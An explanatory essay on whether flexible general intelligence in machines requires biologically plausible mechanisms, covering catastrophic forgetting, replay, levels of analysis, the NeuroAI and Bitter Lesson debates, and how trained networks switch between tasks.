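# Does flexible general intelligence in machines need biologically plausible mechanisms?

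## What the question asks: flexibility, tasks and biological plausibility

Researchers in artificial intelligence and neuroscience both ask whether flexible general intelligence in machines needs biologically plausible mechanisms. Animals move between many tasks in a day, learn new ones late in life and keep most of the old ones. Modern AI runs on programs called artificial neural networks. Engineers long trained a separate network for each task, and a network then trained on a new task usually lost its skill at the old one. Some researchers conclude that machines will need mechanisms taken from the brain to match an animal's flexibility. Others think that optimisation, with enough data and computing power, can produce the same flexibility without them. The two groups often mean different things by "flexible", "optimisation", "biologically plausible" and "need", and some of the disagreement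 changes once those words are defined.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit adds up the signals it receives from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network for images, in which the early layers might detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These detectors emerge from training and are not written by hand.

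Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. Repeating this step is called gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes the weights as knobs that a numerical optimiser turns.

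Nearly every neural network in use gets its weights from training. The same paper describes a recent exception, which a computer science laboratory at MIT publicised in November 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra read the weights of a failing controller for a simulated car and repaired it in one reply by rewriting 3.5% of them, without gradient descent.

A language model is a neural network that, in its basic form, learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Once people start to use the model, its weights mostly stay fixed. The model can still adapt to instructions and examples in the text it receives without changing its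 weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

### Three abilities under one word

Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, define flexibility broadly enough to cover factories as well as brains. A flexible system adapts easily from being good at one task to being good at a related one, and it copes with a diversity of tasks. The definition does not require the system to remain good at the old task afterwards, as animals routinely do. With that added, flexibility covers three abilities, which a single example can show. Suppose a network must sort pictures of coloured shapes into a left and a right pile. It learns to sort them by size, with large shapes on the left, and later by colour, with red shapes on the left.

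Task switching means using both rules after the network has learned them. An instruction or some other cue indicates which rule applies, so the same picture, such as a large blue square, has to go left under one rule and right under the other. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, review evidence that people are slower and less accurate when they switch between tasks. They also describe a similar sorting problem that their group gave to human volunteers, who had to decide which trees to plant when leafiness determined success in one garden and branchiness in the other.

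Continual learning means learning the colour rule after the size rule without losing the size rule. Neural networks are bad at this, and a small example shows why. Two numbers describe each picture, *s* for size (+1 for large, −1 for small) and *c* for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The network computes *w₁s* + *w₂c* and sends the picture left if the result is positive. It starts with weights (1, 0), which sort perfectly by size. It then trains on colour alone, with the four kinds of picture equally common and squared error as the loss, which is therefore *w₁*² + (*w₂* − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent shrinks *w₁* by a fifth and moves *w₂* a fifth of the remaining way towards 1. After three steps the weights are about (0.51, 0.49), and the network still sorts every picture correctly by size. After four they are about (0.41, 0.59), so colour decides the result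 whenever the two rules conflict, and accuracy on the size task drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. The colour loss has no term for the size task, so training shrinks *w₁* even though sorting by size depends on it.

That collapse is called catastrophic forgetting: training on something new rapidly and drastically erases what a network had learned before. The two-weight network could never have held both rules, because it has no input to indicate which one applies. Larger networks have enough capacity, but they forget too. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a network that loses task A while training on task B can learn both well if the examples are mixed together, so the problem is the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight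 changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. Three years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that they do not, and called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than any forgetting in humans.

The largest models still have this problem. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on continual-learning research at Google, says that as of October 2026 the main language models stay largely static after pretraining, lose anything they pick up in context when the session ends, and are prone to catastrophic forgetting when repeatedly fine-tuned on new data.

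The remaining ability is handling a new task. Suppose the sorting network must put large red shapes on the left and everything else on the right, or sort shapes by number of corners. Picking out large red shapes recombines rules the network already has, much as a cook who has kneaded bread dough and made tomato sauce can combine them to make a first pizza, an example from Flesch and colleagues. Sorting by corners is a harder test because it requires a feature that neither earlier task rewarded, so success at recombination is only weak evidence that the network can do it.

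In practice, a system can have some of these abilities without others. A language model with frozen weights can switch between many tasks, and can often pick up an unfamiliar one from a few examples in its input, yet it does no continual learning in the strict sense. A single score may also not show which ability is missing. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network with 0% accuracy on an old task and 100% on a new one, which has the same average as a network that kept the old task intact and learned nothing new.

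### Two ways to optimise for a task

Task-specific optimisation means training a system only to score well on stated tasks, with no requirement that it resemble a brain. The phrase has two opposing senses.

In the narrow sense, it means one network per task. An engineer trains one network on size and another on colour, and sends each picture to whichever network the instruction calls for. Mayer and colleagues describe classical machine learning this way, as improvement at one task through training. Forgetting cannot occur, because training on colour does not change the size network. But storage grows with every task, nothing one network learns about shapes helps the other, and somebody or something has to identify the task first. Van de Ven and colleagues treat separate networks as the naive solution, which any more sophisticated method has to beat by sharing what the tasks have in common.

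In the broad sense it means one network that trains on many tasks at once, with the size and colour examples shuffled together and a cue attached to each. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to suit the whole mixture. A general model does this on a large scale, since the text it learns to predict includes translation, arithmetic, argument and computer code. The difficulty comes when a new task is added after training. Training on the new data alone makes the network forget earlier tasks, and van de Ven and colleagues report that even continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Companies therefore tend to retrain from scratch on all the data at intervals, despite the expense.

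An argument that optimisation cannot produce flexibility may hold for separate networks but not for a general model. A general model's success at switching between tasks does not show that it can keep learning.

### What counts as biologically plausible

Describing the brain needs the same care. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed three levels at which to describe anything that processes information: the goal of the computation (the computational level), the procedure that reaches the goal (the algorithmic level), and the physical realisation of the procedure (the implementational level). *Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) illustrates them with sorting a list of numbers. The goal is a list in ascending order. Bubble sort and quicksort both achieve it, at different speeds. A digital computer is one device that can run either of them, and engineers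 have also built working computers out of Tinkertoys. More than one procedure can therefore reach the same goal, and each can run on more than one kind of device.

Replay, the practice of training on old experience alongside new material, looks different at each level:

- **Goal.** The system should keep its old skills while it learns from a world that presents one task at a time.
- **Procedure.** Old examples, stored or regenerated, come back among the new ones. The quantity to minimise becomes the loss on the current data plus the loss on the replayed data, which approximates the mixed training that networks cope with well.
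- **Physical realisation.** In mammals the hippocampus, a brain structure that records new experience quickly, reactivates earlier patterns of neural activity during sleep and rest, while the cortex absorbs them slowly. In a machine, a block of computer memory holds past data.

A machine with such a memory therefore shares the brain's goal and, in outline, its procedure, but has nothing in common with it physically. Whether that makes the machine "like a brain" depends on which level the speaker means. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, care mainly about goals and procedures, so they could describe the replay memory of DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, as "a very primitive hippocampus". Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), also at DeepMind, put the same memory at the bottom level, realisation, along with the choice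 of optimiser, in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. For them, DQN's goal is to maximise reward in the game, its procedure is Q-learning, a way of estimating how much reward each action will lead to, and the memory is a detail of the software. Both classifications are reasonable, and they differ because one takes memory as the system under study and the other takes the whole game-playing agent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between procedure and realisation.

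Arguments about plausibility tend to focus on the physical level, especially learning rules. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) sets three criteria for a plausible rule. Error signals must not travel back through exact copies of the forward weights, each synapse must change using only local information, and learning must not require a separate phase in which ordinary processing stops. Standard network training fails all three. Other papers use different criteria, and *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (2022) notes that a model can be plausible under some definitions but not others.

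Love would drop the term "biologically plausible". Early neural network models were accepted as biologically plausible, although the vast majority had no connection to brain data. ACT-R, a rule-based model of human thought, was considered implausible, although researchers have used it to interpret brain scans. Love proposes naming the data that a model should explain and then comparing models on those data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes the related criticism that claims of biological plausibility usually rest on "rather stylized assumptions about the brain" that are wrong in many details.

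These objections are good reasons not to use "biologically plausible" as general praise. They apply less to a narrower use of the term. In that use, a mechanism is biologically plausible if it could run in real neurons and synapses, given what is known of them, while a design is "brain-inspired" if it borrows any idea from the brain. DQN's memory is brain-inspired. A learning rule that met all three criteria would be a candidate for biological plausibility, but it might still learn badly.

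### What "needed" can mean

In the strongest sense, a mechanism is needed for an ability if no system could have the ability without it. One counterexample refutes such a claim. Continual learning, for example, does not require a hippocampus in this sense, because a system with a separate network for each task keeps all its old skills, provided that something identifies the task.

In a weaker sense, a mechanism is needed if the alternatives take too much data, computing power, memory or time to be practical. Van de Ven and colleagues write that replay seems to play an "important and perhaps necessary role" in large and complex continual learning problems. They also note that replaying relatively small amounts of old data can be enough, which matters when the alternative is to rerun weeks of training. What is practical depends on the user and changes as chips get cheaper. A company that can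 afford to retrain every few months may not need a mechanism that a robot with a small battery needs today.

In the weakest sense, "need" means that the mechanism helps. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. An ablation can show that a part contributes to that system, but not that a differently built system would need it, so it cannot establish need in either of the stronger senses.

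Three abilities, three levels and three senses of "needed" give 27 versions of the question, each with its own answer. Full retraining shows how much the answers to similar versions can differ. It works without anything physically like a hippocampus, so continual learning does not need that physical mechanism. But as a procedure, full retraining is an extreme form of replay, because it brings back all the old examples. Its success therefore cannot show that continual learning can do without replay as a procedure. The need for replay hardly arises in task switching, because a network with fixed weights that already holds both sorting rules is not learning anything that could overwrite them.

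## The case from animals and the case from engineering

Each camp has a general argument that does not depend on any one mechanism. Researchers who look to biology point out that animals already have the flexibility engineers want. Those who trust optimisation point to the history of AI, in which general methods and more computing power have repeatedly beaten designs based on how people think. Both arguments are sound in some steps and weak in others.

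### The brain as an existence proof

Hassabis and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. The space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, and probably very few of them work.
2. The human brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible.
3. Engineers looking for a working design should therefore study the brain closely.

The claim that working designs are rare is a guess, though a reasonable one. Rarity also matters less when something guides the search. If a network had 1,000 weights and each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and nobody could find a good one by trying them at random. Engineers routinely train much larger networks because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. But that slope guides only the choice of weights. People mostly choose the architecture, the learning rule and the kind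 of memory by trying out ideas, and a working example helps a great deal with those choices.

Brains show that general intelligence is possible, but not that every generally intelligent system must resemble a brain. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, yet aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The existence of human intelligence also does not show which features of the brain matter, because it equally supports the importance of the hippocampus, neurons that communicate in pulses, and the blood supply.

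Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to mimic neural circuits closely. So they claim only that studying the brain helps, which is the weakest sense of "needed". They expect that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain runs an algorithm engineers already have, that supports using the algorithm as a component of a general system, and may justify more work on it even if it still performs poorly.

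Finding a mechanism in the brain is weaker evidence that machines need it than it looks, because evolution worked under constraints that don't apply to machines. A human brain has to grow from a single cell and run on about 20 watts. An animal may depend on a mechanism that solves one of those problems even if a machine in a data centre has no use for it.

### What AI took from biology

People usually defend this advice by pointing to history. Hassabis and colleagues trace deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, to the study of brains and animals. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues instead that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas moved mostly from AI to neuroscience.

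Convolutional networks, the standard example, show how both readings can arise. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some respond to an edge at one position and others to the same edge across a small range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with a similar structure in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained another such network on handwritten postcodes, using backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. A convolutional network scans the whole image with the same small detector. A detector of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer of 10,000 units that each had a separate weight for every pixel would need 100 million.

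The local detectors in convolutional networks came from biology, but weight sharing, which does the most to reduce the number of parameters, is not biologically plausible. Each cortical cell has its own synapses, and neuroscientists know of no process that copies what one cell learns to all the cells that respond to other parts of the scene.

Reinforcement learning has a different history. Its central method, temporal-difference learning, grew out of experiments on animal behaviour. The system keeps an estimate V of how much reward each situation will lead to, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

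V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *s′* the next one, *r* any reward received on the way, α a step size and γ a discount on later rewards. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so V(bell) = 1, and a light now comes on before the bell, with no food. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first trial raises V(light) from 0 to 0.1, because the light led to something the dog already valued. A rule that updated values only when food arrived would learn nothing about the light. Animals do learn to respond to the light, an effect psychologists call second-order conditioning, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had this effect in mind when they developed the method.

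Temporal-difference learning drew on psychology. Hassabis and colleagues explicitly count psychology as neuroscience, so part of the historical dispute is about what "neuroscience" means. AI later helped neuroscientists interpret brain recordings. In 1997, years after engineers had the algorithm, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it to explain why certain dopamine neurons fire when they do.

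That case also illustrates Gershman's "innocent eye" objection to reading algorithms off the brain, which is that nobody can analyse neural data without assumptions about what to look for. Researchers could recognise a prediction error in the firing of dopamine neurons because they already had a theory that included one. Engineers who hope to discover an unknown algorithm in neural recordings may not be able to make sense of the recordings until somebody has invented that algorithm.

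A weaker heuristic, convergence, still holds: if engineers and evolution arrive at similar solutions, the solution is probably a good one. This is close to what Hassabis and colleagues call validation, and it works best when the solutions arise independently. Convolutional networks and the visual cortex are a poor example because Fukushima based his design on the cortex. Dopamine and temporal-difference learning are a better example, though not a perfect one, because the algorithm also drew on research into animal learning.

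Recent evidence on the exchange of ideas between the fields supports the same conclusion. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), published in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations and found a real and growing but narrow link. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, and much of what neuroscience gives AI is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience, yet still regards the brain as the only known system with full, general intelligence. Commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series object that citation counts miss the people who carried ideas between the fields, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. The first objection is a fair criticism of the method,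 but the parallels are weaker evidence of influence because they can come from convergence as easily as from borrowing.

A day after Duarte's analysis, The Transmitter published *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford. The interview presents his account as one in which neuroscience and AI are diverging but might still meet. Its caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may yet have secrets to offer AI in the long term. An essay in the same magazine, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that the divergence will continue.

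### What animals inherit

Sussillo was also one of 27 researchers, among them the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who made a more specific argument from animals. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, reason as follows:

1. Systems trained from scratch for one task are brittle.
2. Animals are flexible, and they do not start from scratch, because evolution has already equipped them with useful structure.
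3. Understanding the neural circuits behind animal flexibility could therefore make AI much more flexible.

Their evidence of brittleness includes *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A network can learn to beat people at it from the pixels and the score, but a small change to the rules, or to a few pixels, can ruin its play. This is because the network learned which action goes with which pixels, and its training didn't require it to learn about balls and paddles. They worry about self-driving cars for the same reason. A car's software may not recognize that a crate falling from a lorry is dangerous until it has trained on such accidents, and may then treat a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle.

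These are good objections to training a separate network for each task. They apply poorly to a general model, which does not start from scratch on each new task. Zador and colleagues knew about such methods and judged in 2022 that none came close to the flexibility of most animals. But they were judging the systems of the time, and the range of tasks that one model can handle has grown greatly since then.

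The evidence on inheritance is much stronger, but it is an odd argument against optimisation, because Zador and colleagues describe evolution as an optimisation process. Natural selection adjusts genomes over hundreds of millions of years and learning adjusts synapses over one lifetime, so an animal results from a long optimisation followed by a short one. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning also runs a long optimisation before a short one. The argument supports the need for a good starting point, which a machine could get without copying any neural circuit.

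Animals and artificial networks differ, though, in how much information their starting point can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits (three quarters of a gigabyte). The brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons with thousands of connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring list would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. An animal must therefore inherit a compact set of rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests, in The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, turning it into an algorithm that would let artificial networks learn from less data.

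A general model does not pass through such a bottleneck, because its makers copy all its weights. Whether compression itself produces flexibility is an open empirical question. Compressing a design into a small description might keep only what is useful across many situations, or it might just be a limitation of having to reproduce through a single cell.

### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. Zador and colleagues propose testing behaviour in a physical world instead. An artificial animal, in a robot body or a simulated one, would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The programme would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and move on to fish, rodents and primates,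 with recordings of real animals as the standard. In 2022 no system was close to passing.

The proposal relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that abstract thought evolved recently and depends on much older sensorimotor skill. If so, most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals, and the remaining step to human intelligence is fairly small. Evolution proceeded in that order, but engineers have not had to, since machines acquired a good deal of abstract skill first. When GPT-4 was a leading model, Zador's column listed essays, bar exams and mathematical proofs among the things AI did well, but noted that no AI could stalk an antelope or spin a web. Machines learned their abstract skill from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired the sensorimotor foundation indirectly, but they did not have to develop it themselves.

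The test depends only on behaviour, which is a large advantage for settling the question. A simulated beaver that learned by ordinary gradient descent could pass, and would then be strong evidence that beaver-level skill does not need a beaver's learning mechanisms. But the test measures resemblance to an animal rather than flexibility, so a machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail, and one that could only reproduce a beaver's habits would pass. Zador and colleagues think that adapting a successful artificial animal to another species may be straightforward. Doing so would demonstrate the flexibility that the test does not measure, but the idea that it would be easy is still a conjecture.

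They also answer the aeroplane comparison that critics of brain-inspired AI often make. They point out that aviation pioneers did study birds, and that aeronautical engineers are not trying to match birds. Engineers who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have to look closely at how birds do it. This reply works if flexible intelligence is like landing on a branch, a skill so specific that the animal's solution is the obvious place to look, but not if it is more like speed or range, which engineers achieved without copying birds. The analogy doesn't show which of these flexible intelligence resembles.

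### Data, energy and competing goals

Zador's column gives three further reasons to study brains, and they support rather different conclusions.

Data efficiency bears most directly on flexibility. Models like GPT-4 were trained on dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak. The toddler also benefits from a very long evolutionary history, but whatever its ancestors passed on had to fit in a genome of under a gigabyte, so its start is still remarkably efficient. However, a model needs its terabytes only once, for all tasks, and can often learn a later task from a few examples.

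Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same energy would run one brain for about 5,700 years, or about 285 brains from birth to age 20. However, engineers can copy a trained model any number of times, while every child has to start learning again. The column estimates that a live conversation with a trained model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a whole brain, though that ratio depends on how many conversations the same chips handle at once.

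The brain probably uses so little energy because its neurons fire rarely and it tolerates noise. Neurons use most of their energy on spikes, the brief pulses they send to one another, and cells in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds on average. Up to 90% of spikes can fail to release any chemical signal at the synapse, whereas one flipped bit can crash a digital computer, so engineers use energy to keep every 0 and 1 distinct. Zador concedes that nobody really understands how to build artificial networks that compute with such sparse spikes.

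None of this shows that flexibility requires spikes. A machine could be as flexible as a squirrel and use a thousand times the power, so the argument is about practical need, which matters much more for a small robot than for a data centre. Gershman once proposed that the directors of a new institute at Harvard limit its computing power to the wattage of a light bulb if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, but they did not take up the suggestion.

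The remaining reason, according to the column, is that AI systems typically optimise for a single objective, while animals balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. But an engineer can combine several objectives into one number, for example by minimising *a*L₁ + *b*L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the losses for two goals and *a* and *b* set their importance. The hard part is choosing *a* and *b*, and changing them when circumstances change, as hunger changes an animal's priorities. Even according to the column, nobody has yet clearly stated the computational problem that animals solve here, so it is too early to say that solving it needs a particular mechanism.

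### The bitter lesson and a reply

The best-known argument from engineering comes from Richard Sutton, the same researcher who helped to develop temporal-difference learning from animal experiments. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a pattern from 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
2. This helps at first and is satisfying to do.
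3. Progress then stalls, because the built-in knowledge makes it harder to exploit more computation.
4. The breakthrough comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave the discovering to the machine.

Four cases support the pattern. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. The same reversal happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

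Sutton's cases are good evidence against building people's beliefs about their own thinking into machines. They are much weaker evidence against biological mechanisms in general, because a researcher's intuition about how people play chess differs from a measured property of synapses. Replay or a local learning rule would add no knowledge of chess, space or objects, and either could count as a general method of discovery in Sutton's sense if it kept improving with more computation. His warning applies more naturally to proposals that build in specific content, such as an innate notion of physical objects, though evolution seems to have built some of that content into animals.

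The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that the successful systems also depend on human design that Sutton does not count. People designed convolution so that a network that learns to recognize a cat in one corner of an image can also recognize it in another. They also choose the architecture and the training regime, and encode what they want in the labels. Sutton's essay credits modern vision systems with "convolution and certain kinds of invariances", so the two agree that these systems use such features but disagree about how much that matters. Brooks's objection shows that general methods still need a designer, but the designer need not take any ideas from biology.

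Another objection concerns colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. Brooks describes a driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red. Brooks thinks a built-in colour stage would help, and that collecting enough examples for a network to learn colour constancy would only move the human work elsewhere. The example supports building in a mechanism that people have, but more data sometimes closes such gaps, and one error by one network cannot show which remedy is better.

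Brooks also objects to how much computing power and energy machines need. By some accounts, the time for computing power on a chip to double was stretching from one year to twenty, and a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computers, compared with 20 for the brain. One reader countered that people need about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while a machine might train in days. The two could use similar amounts of energy, since 10,000 hours at 20 watts is 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks answered that 10,000 hours is the time needed for expertise, and that children learn in seconds many concepts that some networks need millions of examples to learn.

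AI kept growing even as chip improvement slowed, because companies bought far more chips and spent far more on electricity. Sutton's prediction has therefore held up better than Brooks expected. Brooks's advice to count all the resources a system uses still stands, particularly for a robot that must carry its own battery.

### Good at one thing, or at many

Each system in Sutton's four cases did only one job, a limitation that Brooks does not raise. The methods were general, in that search and learning worked for chess, Go, speech and images, but the program that beat Kasparov could not have transcribed a sentence. If an engineer used gradient descent to train ten networks, and each beat the best human at a different game, this would show that the method was general, but not that one network could play all ten games or learn an eleventh without losing the others. General models provide evidence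 about this that the chess and Go victories could not.

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs a machine with flexible general intelligence. In *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?*, a set of interviews by Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023), Pieter Goltstein, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, says he finds AI that solves protein folding very interesting but is not sure that the same AI also needs to drive anyone home. *The argument for single-purpose robots* (2017), a commentary on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, goes further and argues that human-like robots are implausible, and also undesirable because the world already has 7 billion people. Its example of a useful robot is one that welds 300 cars a day.

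These arguments are about what to build. Goltstein thinks that an AI able to tackle any task should be possible, so the protein-folding example is not evidence either way on whether flexibility requires a brain's mechanisms. It does raise the question of what generality is for, since a specialist system is enough only when somebody knows the task in advance.

Cashin-Garbutt and Kim put their question to 17 neuroscientists who had given seminars at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London. The 17 are a convenience sample from one field, and their answers date from March 2023, but they cover a wide range. Only Teresa Guillamón Vivancos said no outright, arguing that people cannot build what they do not understand. Neural networks count against that argument, since engineers train them without knowing in advance what the weights will represent. Dileep George of DeepMind said yes, and Dmitriy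 Aronov of Columbia University expected AI to replicate everything a human does some day. Xin Jin of East China Normal University thought machines could become more flexible than people, once neuroscientists had worked out how the brain does it.

Others based their doubts on specific features of biology. André Fenton of New York University suspected that the layers of gene regulation and molecular noise that engineers leave out matter to how a brain operates. Fenton added that they might not matter for driving a car, but perhaps would for being a better political leader. Michael Long, also at New York University, expected performance to hit a ceiling until researchers understand cell types and how the branches of a neuron process signals. Alison Barth of Carnegie Mellon University and Julia Harris of the Francis Crick Institute emphasised energy, and Harris wondered whether computers might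 benefit from something like sleep.

Andrew King of the University of Oxford argued that artificial networks trained to recognise speech must be missing key elements of what the brain does, because they were "nowhere near as good as the real brain". Zador's column, written not long afterwards, lists flawless speech recognition among the things AI can already do. The two statements may not conflict outright, because King was thinking of difficult listening conditions. A gap in performance shows that a system lacks something, but that may be data or scale rather than a mechanism found in the brain.

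Mark Walton, also at Oxford, thought AI would probably be at least as flexible as people in certain fields, and that the difficulty would be in regulating when to be flexible. Some famous mathematicians worked on one problem for decades and eventually solved it, when a rational system would probably have given up. A machine could switch tasks on command, keep its old skills and learn new ones quickly, and still be bad at judging when to stop.

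## Choosing among tasks already learned

Artificial networks can now switch between tasks on command, and researchers have analyzed the inner workings of trained networks to find out how they do it. Similar analyses of brain recordings from people and monkeys let researchers compare how artificial networks and brains switch tasks.

### One picture, two answers

The two-weight network that sorted coloured shapes could hold only one rule, because nothing in its input indicated whether size or colour mattered. It needs a cue. Let *k* be +1 when the size rule applies and −1 when the colour rule applies, and place two hidden units between the input and the output:

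- h₁ = max(0, *s* + *k*)
- h₂ = max(0, *c* − *k*)

The picture goes left if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. The max function sets a unit's output to zero when its total input is negative.

Suppose the network receives a large blue square, so *s* = 1 and *c* = −1. With the size cue, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, the total is 1, and the square goes left. With the colour cue, both units are at 0, the total is −1, and the square goes right. The weights are the same in both cases, but the cue silences h₂ during the size task and h₁ during the colour task, so each rule uses a different unit.

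The activity of the two units at any moment is a point with coordinates (h₁, h₂). During the size task the point is always (0, 0) or (2, 0), so it lies on a horizontal line. During the colour task it is always (0, 0) or (0, 2), so it lies on a vertical line. Each line is a subspace, a limited part of the space of all activity patterns the units could produce. A subspace can also be a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A network of 256 units has a 256-dimensional activity space, and a single task usually occupies only a few of those dimensions.

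The tasks do not interfere because the two lines are orthogonal (they meet at right angles). Orthogonal tasks can share units. Suppose size moves the activity along the direction (1, 1) and colour moves it along (1, −1), so that both units take part in both tasks. An output unit with weights (1, 1) then receives *s* + *s* = 2*s* from size and *c* − *c* = 0 from colour. If the colour direction tilts to (1, 0.5), the same output unit receives 2*s* + 1.5*c*. For the large blue square, its input falls from 2 to 0.5, so a little noise could now cause the square to be misclassified.

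Right angles also help during learning. Gradient descent changes each output weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. Training on colour therefore moves the output weights only along (1, −1), which does not affect the response to size. For this reason, researchers also study task cues as a way to protect against forgetting.

### Shared parts in networks with many tasks

Larger networks develop similar arrangements without anyone designing them. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network, whose units feed signals back to one another and so can hold a memory, on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. Some tasks required the network to point towards a stimulus, point away from it, or wait before pointing, while others required it to compare two stimuli or sort them into categories. The tasks came in random order, a rule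 input marked which one applied, and training could change every weight. Groups of units came to specialise in components shared by several tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus. When the team switched off the group for pointing away, performance fell on all the tasks that required it.

The network could also perform some tasks using a combination of other tasks' cues in place of the usual one. It pointed away after a delay when given the cue for pointing away plus the cue for delayed pointing, minus the cue for plain pointing. Combining cues this way failed on tasks that involved matching two stimuli.

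Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, set out to explain why the damage was so selective. They followed the activity of similar networks, most of them trained on 15 tasks, from moment to moment. Two tasks show the method. In both, a direction appears and then disappears, and after a delay the network must respond. In one it points in the remembered direction, and in the other in the opposite direction. A trial goes as follows:

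1. The rule cue comes on, and the activity settles at a fixed point, a pattern that stays the same until the input changes. This is the starting position for whatever comes next.
2. The stimulus appears. Between two stable patterns lies an unstable one, like a ridge between two valleys. The cue shifts the ridge slightly, so the same stimulus sends the activity into one valley in the first task and into the other valley in the second.
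3. The stimulus disappears, and the activity rests somewhere on a ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. Both tasks use the same ring.
4. A signal to respond arrives, and the ring rotates. Until then it lay at right angles to the output weights, so the network could hold its answer without acting on it. Now the output weights pick up the answer.

Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs. The ring is a motif for remembering a direction. Two categorization tasks used a simpler motif, a pair of stable points, one per category. Tasks with little in common had separate motifs. However, the test for this gradually blends one cue into another and checks whether the fixed points move smoothly, so it can miss a smooth path that a different blend would reveal.

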